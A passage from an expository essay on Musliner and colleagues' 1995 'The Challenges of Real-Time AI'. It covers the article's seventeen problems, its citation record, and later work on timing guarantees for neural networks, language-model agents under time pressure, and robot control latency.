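Once a new schedule is ready, the system has to start it without missing a deadline. Musliner and colleagues imagine a schedule for a stable patient that automatically switches to one for shock when certain readings appear. The shock schedule has to be in memory already, and the switch must take a known amount of time. Its tasks may also need data from the old monitoring tasks, so parts of both schedules have to run during the changeover. Two schedules that each need 70% of the processor cannot run together in full, so designers have to decide which tasks can wait. In Musliner's example of a mobile robot, the switch happens only after the robot has stopped somewhere safe, but a system monitoring a patient going into shock cannot pause like this.

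The AI may also have to send messages by a certain time, such as its decision when two treatments conflict, even while the real-time system is changing schedules. The planner and the real-time system need a common language for tasks. A treatment's description must include its expected effect on the patient, for the planner, and the time and equipment it requires, for the scheduler. CIRCA's small test-and-act tasks were an early example, but Musliner and colleagues wanted a language flexible enough to describe complex treatments while still allowing strict control of timing.

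Long AI computations do not fit easily into this arrangement. A diagnosis program may hold many half-tested explanations in memory, so it cannot simply restart after each interruption. Such programs normally use virtual memory, which real-time designers may leave out to keep timing predictable. Including it for the AI can therefore weaken the timing guarantees for everything else on the same processor.

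The planner may also have to send instructions before its plan is complete. If a patient's breathing begins to fail, the controller should increase the oxygen immediately and work out the rest of the treatment afterwards. Elboher, Shperberg and colleagues explain in *Metareasoning for Interleaved Planning and Execution* that acting early gives the search more time, but the first action may be wrong, and some actions are irreversible. Increasing oxygen is a good early action because the controller can reduce it again, whereas it can't remove a drug once injected.

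### How well the agenda holds together

Musliner and colleagues write that they found the problems by examining the demands of the three designs, which explains much of the list. Embedded AI needs predictable searches, and the cooperative approach needs messages, schedule swaps and a shared language. The list covers the embedded real-time design less well. None of the seventeen problems is specifically about its main weakness, the unpredictable time that rule matching can take. The list also has no separate entry for coordinating reflexes with deliberation.

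Several of the AI problems would exist without hard deadlines. One is how to predict gradual processes. If an intravenous drip should empty in 20 minutes but is still 90 percent full after 10, the system should treat incorrect insertion as a possible cause. Another is how to choose under uncertainty, as when a higher respirator flow will help now but may cause harm if continued too long. Commitments between agents are more closely connected to timing, because they determine how strict a deadline is. A diagnostic program must keep up with a living patient, but has much longer when it helps explain past deaths for a hearing.

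"The Challenges of Real-Time AI" does not rank the seventeen problems or say what would count as solving them. It sets no target for how far a search's worst case may exceed its average, and it proposes no common test for comparing systems. It illustrates nearly every problem with the intensive-care unit but does not turn that example into a benchmark. This makes progress hard to judge, since a faster search or a better profile counts as an advance even if no complete system can yet offer a guarantee.

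Perception is another gap in the agenda. Most of the examples start with usable readings such as blood pressure, and learning appears mainly as a way to acquire reactions. There is no sustained discussion of systems that learn to interpret images or other raw signals, or of how long such systems take and how often they are wrong.

Garvey and Lesser's 1994 survey in the journal *Real-Time Systems* covers many of the same systems but examines what each had to simplify. Some assumed that tasks were independent, that deadlines were flexible, or that deciding what to compute took no time. Assuming independence made it possible to calculate the best way to divide time among anytime algorithms. But Musliner objects that realistic tasks depend on one another, as when a robot gains little from deciding whether to pick up a part it has not located. The survey also has a category, missing from the list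 of seventeen, for the time spent deciding what to compute. That time matters because a scheduler that takes 100 ms to find the best use of the next 100 ms leaves no time for the work.

The survey also uses a less strict standard. Garvey and Lesser write that in real-time AI it is often enough to reach the required quality on time on average, without a guarantee for any particular task. By that standard, a design-to-time system that misses a few deadlines may be a success. Musliner and colleagues could not accept that standard for intensive care. But Garvey and Lesser expected that some behaviour in critical situations would need conventional real-time guarantees, and one of the designs they suggested for future work puts AI reasoning on top of a hard real-time scheduler.

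## Who cited the article and where its questions stand

### The citation record

In *Issues on building software for hardware agents*, Hexmoor and Kortenkamp (1995) called "The Challenges of Real-Time AI" (1995) an "excellent article" on a new subfield that AI and real-time control researchers were defining. Their paper reports on a symposium about robot software that they chaired in spring 1995. Musliner was their colleague on its programme committee.

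Hexmoor and Kortenkamp cite the article only as a survey for further reading, but they describe the problem in much the same way. They write that most robot architectures run their control rules as quickly as possible and hope that this is fast enough. They name CIRCA as an exception because it can build plans with guaranteed execution times. Their text swaps two dates, giving 1993 for the article and 1995 for CIRCA. Their reference list has the correct years, so a reader who looks up "Musliner et al. (1993)" finds the CIRCA paper.

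Hexmoor and Kortenkamp saw researchers converging on a robot architecture with three layers. Fast reactions run at the bottom and a planner runs at the top. The middle layer turns the planner's tasks into sets of reactions, checks whether these are working, and tries another method if they are not. This resembles the cooperative approach with an intermediary added. They write that nobody yet knew how the middle layer could coordinate reactions and planning, which run at very different speeds.

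Influence beyond this paper is harder to document. In 1996, Stankovic and twelve other specialists set out a research agenda in *Strategic Directions in Real-Time and Embedded Systems*. They observed that existing scheduling tests were too pessimistic for tasks whose execution times vary widely, as those of AI searches do. They also wanted a theory of guarantees for environments that are not fully predictable. They did not cite the 1995 article, but they cited only six works, so the omission is weak evidence that it didn't influence them.

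The bibliography site Researchr and the ISI index both misspell the article's title, and neither gives a usable total of its citations. Researchr lists it as "The Challenges of Real-Time All" with zero citations, although Hexmoor and Kortenkamp's paper cites it. The ISI index lists it as "The Challenges of Real-Time AL" with a "citations number" of 15, but this is the number of works that the article cites. Such misspellings may split the article's citations across several records.

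The University of Maryland's repository lists 6,411 PDF downloads of the longer technical report by Musliner and colleagues, and 538 downloads of a PostScript file. These figures show interest in the report, but not when people downloaded it or how they used it.

### Planning with deadlines, thirty years on

Some later researchers worked on the same questions without citing the article. In *Real-Time BDI Agents* (2022), Traldi, Bruschetti and colleagues started from a common way of programming agents in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. They objected that these agents ignore time when deciding what to do, and so respond late when overloaded.

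In their design, every goal has a deadline and a priority. The agent first looks for a stored plan that will reach the goal in time. If it has none, a planning program produces one, with a start time and duration for each action. Before the plan runs, a second layer checks whether its tasks fit on the processor alongside those already running. If they don't fit, the second layer alerts the top layer, which has to reconsider. The 1994 report had called for this kind of feedback between scheduler and planner. A third layer then runs the tasks, normally the one with the nearest deadline first.

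Traldi and colleagues tested the design in a video game in which robots collect resources. They found that the planner ignores processor time, so it may have several robots act at once even when the computations for their actions exceed the available capacity. The agent also reacts slowly to surprises. When a player picks up a robot and puts it down elsewhere, the agent detects the change only after the robot's current movement has ended, so a guaranteed response time would have to include that wait.

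They describe this as the first framework they know of to combine deadlines, computing capacity, scheduling and planning in such an agent. CIRCA combined planning with guaranteed schedules in 1993, but they do not cite it either. At least some researchers seem to have returned to the problem without knowing the earlier work.

### Why neural networks are hard to time

Musliner and his co-authors were mainly worried about search, whose running time can vary enormously. Robots and vehicles now rely heavily on neural networks, whose running time can also vary, though they look much easier to schedule. A typical image-recognition network runs every picture through the same layers, with nearly the same amount of arithmetic each time. On real hardware, its worst-case running time is still often well above its average, because the time also depends on the memory, the processor and whatever else is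 running.

One reason is that other programs can slow a network's loading from memory. In an invented example, a network is too large for a chip's own memory, so the chip loads it in ten pieces. Each piece takes 8 ms to load and 6 ms to run, and the chip can load one piece while it runs the previous one. The network then takes 86 ms, which is 80 ms to load all the pieces plus 6 ms to run the last one. If another program uses the same memory connection and doubles the loading time, the network takes 166 ms to do the same arithmetic.

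In *Research Challenges for Combined Autonomy, AI, and Real-Time Assurance* (2021), Abdelzaher, Baruah and colleagues traced part of the problem to cost. Manufacturers of cars and drones prefer cheap general-purpose processors, whose designers aim for good average speed rather than good worst-case speed. Abdelzaher and colleagues propose measuring networks extensively on such hardware and building timing models from the results. This is practical, but it has the same weakness that Musliner and colleagues criticised in testing, since the slowest measured run may not be the slowest possible.

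An attacker can make the gap much larger. Abdelzaher and colleagues report an experiment by Shumailov and co-authors, who designed inputs that were no larger than normal but made a network use up to 30 times more energy and time. Hardware and software take shortcuts that save time on ordinary inputs, and the experiment used inputs on which these shortcuts failed. The result is a large gap between the average and worst case, the same problem that made search so hard to schedule.

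### Interrupting a network

Another problem arises when several networks share a processor. Buttazzo (2024) explains in *Bridging AI with Real-Time Systems* that developers built the standard software and chips for uses in which timing did not matter, so a network normally runs to the end once it has started. If an urgent task arrives just after an unimportant one has begun, it has to wait. Real-time researchers call this priority inversion and have studied it extensively. Buttazzo considers it serious enough to keep current AI methods out of safety-critical systems.

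Buttazzo introduced a method that shortens an urgent network's wait by splitting other networks into stages. To illustrate with invented figures, an unimportant network takes 80 ms, and an urgent one takes 20 ms and has a deadline of 50 ms. If the urgent network arrives just after the other has started, it finishes after 100 ms and misses its deadline. If the unimportant network is split into four stages of 20 ms, the urgent one waits for at most one stage and finishes within 40 ms. In the 1995 article's terms, this is embedded AI. Buttazzo claims only that the method makes execution more predictable, but it could support a guarantee if engineers had a reliable upper limit on each stage's running time.

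The method also ranks the objects a driverless car should examine. A laser sensor measures their distances, and the system puts the closest first. Buttazzo himself says that fast-moving objects should also get more attention, but ranking by distance alone does not ensure this. A parked car five metres away would come before a lorry approaching quickly from thirty.

Abdelzaher and colleagues point out that such rankings are circular. To spend less effort on trees than on pedestrians, a system must first tell them apart, which is the work the ranking was meant to save. A cheap distance sensor can help, but it may miss something important. The system also has to remember a car that disappears behind a truck for a minute, because the car may pull out in front.

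### Less accurate answers in less time

A neural network split into stages can also produce an answer after each stage and improve it if there is time, as in the older idea of anytime algorithms. Abdelzaher and colleagues compare this with keeping several networks of different sizes and using a small one at low resolution for the less important parts of an image. This alternative resembles design-to-time, in which a system chooses among complete methods.

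In the work they cite, choosing among networks gave better results. Engineers can train each network for its own size, whereas a single network's early answers have to share internal settings that suit none of them perfectly. But all the networks must be in memory at once, or switching between them takes too long. It was also unclear whether early answers would work for every task, including object detection.

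A vehicle can sometimes gain time to compute by slowing down. During a 200 ms computation, a car travels 3 metres at 15 metres per second, but only 1 metre at 5 metres per second. Abdelzaher and colleagues therefore suggest that cars slow down in crowded streets. Musliner had considered the same solution for CIRCA's conveyor belt. The car must keep recalculating the trade-off between computing time and travel time, because its passengers also want to arrive on time.

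### The research agenda in 2025

The journal *Real-Time Systems* returned to these questions in 2025 with two short papers on research directions: *Research directions for real-time implementation of AI algorithms* (Abdeddaïm, Dridi and Dumont) and *Timing guarantees for inference of AI models in embedded systems* (Lee, Kang and colleagues). Lee, Kang and colleagues discuss how to run trained networks on small devices and list four obstacles: limited memory, limited energy, several networks running at once, and different processors in one device.

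Lee and colleagues report no experiments. They mention that a network's running time can vary by a few milliseconds, a figure from a 2022 paper on object tracking, but give no worst-case bound of their own. Their proposals include a scheduler that uses measured performance to adjust which networks run and in what order, and software that loads one part of a network while another runs. They also want automated network-design programs to reject any design that would miss its deadline.

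They do not cite the 1995 article, but their agenda overlaps with it in scheduler feedback and the choice among alternative methods. They propose to predict with some probability whether a network will meet its deadline, which is a weaker guarantee than the worst-case certainty Musliner and colleagues wanted for dangerous processes. They also go further by planning a common benchmark, which the list of seventeen problems did not include.

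### Language models that have to hurry

With language models, running times again vary as they did with search. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it may first write thousands of tokens of reasoning. Nobody knows beforehand how many it will need. In October 2026, two groups of researchers tested what happens when the surroundings change while a model is still writing.

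In *Realtime-Bench* (2026), Tang, Yang and colleagues built 50 tasks, 30 on simulated websites and 20 in games. In one, a model has to win a live auction without bidding more than $3,600. In another, it steers a moving snake towards five apples. They tested 12 models while the tasks ran at normal speed. The best success rate was 44 percent, and no model completed more than 36 percent of the tasks in all three attempts.

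To find out why, they ran six of the models under two more conditions. In one, the task paused while the model computed. In the other, simulated time advanced by one second for every 64 tokens, regardless of server speed, so 640 tokens of reasoning delayed an action by ten seconds. The table gives the success rates of two models at high reasoning effort.

| Model | Task paused | 64 tokens per second | Normal speed |
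|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70% | 34% | 24% |

Both models could do most of the tasks when the task paused for them. Slow servers explain part of the drop in performance at normal speed, but most of the drop remained when every token took the same amount of time. The models were writing too much for the time they had. More reasoning helped all six models when the task paused, but it had mixed effects under time pressure.

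Speed alone was not enough either. The model Jev 1.13 answered in less than a second but completed only 8 percent of the tasks in all three attempts. People acted every 0.87 seconds on average and succeeded in 72 percent of the games, while the best model managed 31.7 percent. On the websites, people succeeded only 7.3 percent of the time, compared with 52.2 percent for the strongest model, probably because people needed longer to read unfamiliar instructions.

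These agents resemble embedded AI without its scheduler, because each decision has to arrive in time but nothing limits how long the model takes. A token limit would work like a limit on search and would sometimes stop the model before it had chosen an action. Success in three attempts is only a test result and doesn't guarantee that later decisions will arrive in time. Musliner and colleagues would have called such a system "coincidently real-time" at best.

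### Models that write their own reflexes

The second experiment came closer to the cooperative approach. In *Gym-Anything-RT*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) used AI agents to build 100 small games that require quick reactions. In one, the player has to enter a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 9 percent of the games at normal speed. It passed 48 percent when the games ran 16 times slower, 57 percent when they ran 64 times slower, and 75 percent when they paused while it was thinking.

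Aggarwal and Welleck then let the model write and run programs, and its score at normal speed rose from 9 to 31 percent. For the moving keyboard, it wrote a script that found the keys in the image and clicked them within 200 ms. In another game, a script tracked the markings on moving gears and calculated when to release a clutch. The slow model determined what the fast program would do, much as CIRCA's AI subsystem selected reactions for its real-time subsystem.

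Unlike GPT-6 Astra, CIRCA checked in advance that its reactions would meet their deadlines. Astra's scripts were fast but had no such guarantee, and the model still failed 69 percent of the games. Aggarwal and Welleck note that such scripts are hard to write when a program cannot reliably extract the necessary information from the image, or when the model cannot prepare for the situation in advance.

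The games were also harsher than the settings for which Musliner designed CIRCA, which depended on being able to stall safely while its planner worked. Automated reviewers checked the games for shortcuts, such as a brake that would stop the moving parts, so that play would have to be in real time. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a slow model might control a machine that can stop and wait.

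Robots face the same delay between seeing and acting. According to Aggarwal and Welleck, roboticists either let the robot keep moving while the model computes, or predict what the situation will be when the next action begins. Suppose a model supplies 500 ms of movement at a time and needs 300 ms to compute the next 500 ms. It has to start computing no later than 200 ms into the current movement. If a computation takes 600 ms, the robot runs out of instructions even if the model started as soon as the current movement began. Unlike CIRCA's repeating plans, a stored movement ends, so such a robot also needs a safe way to stop.
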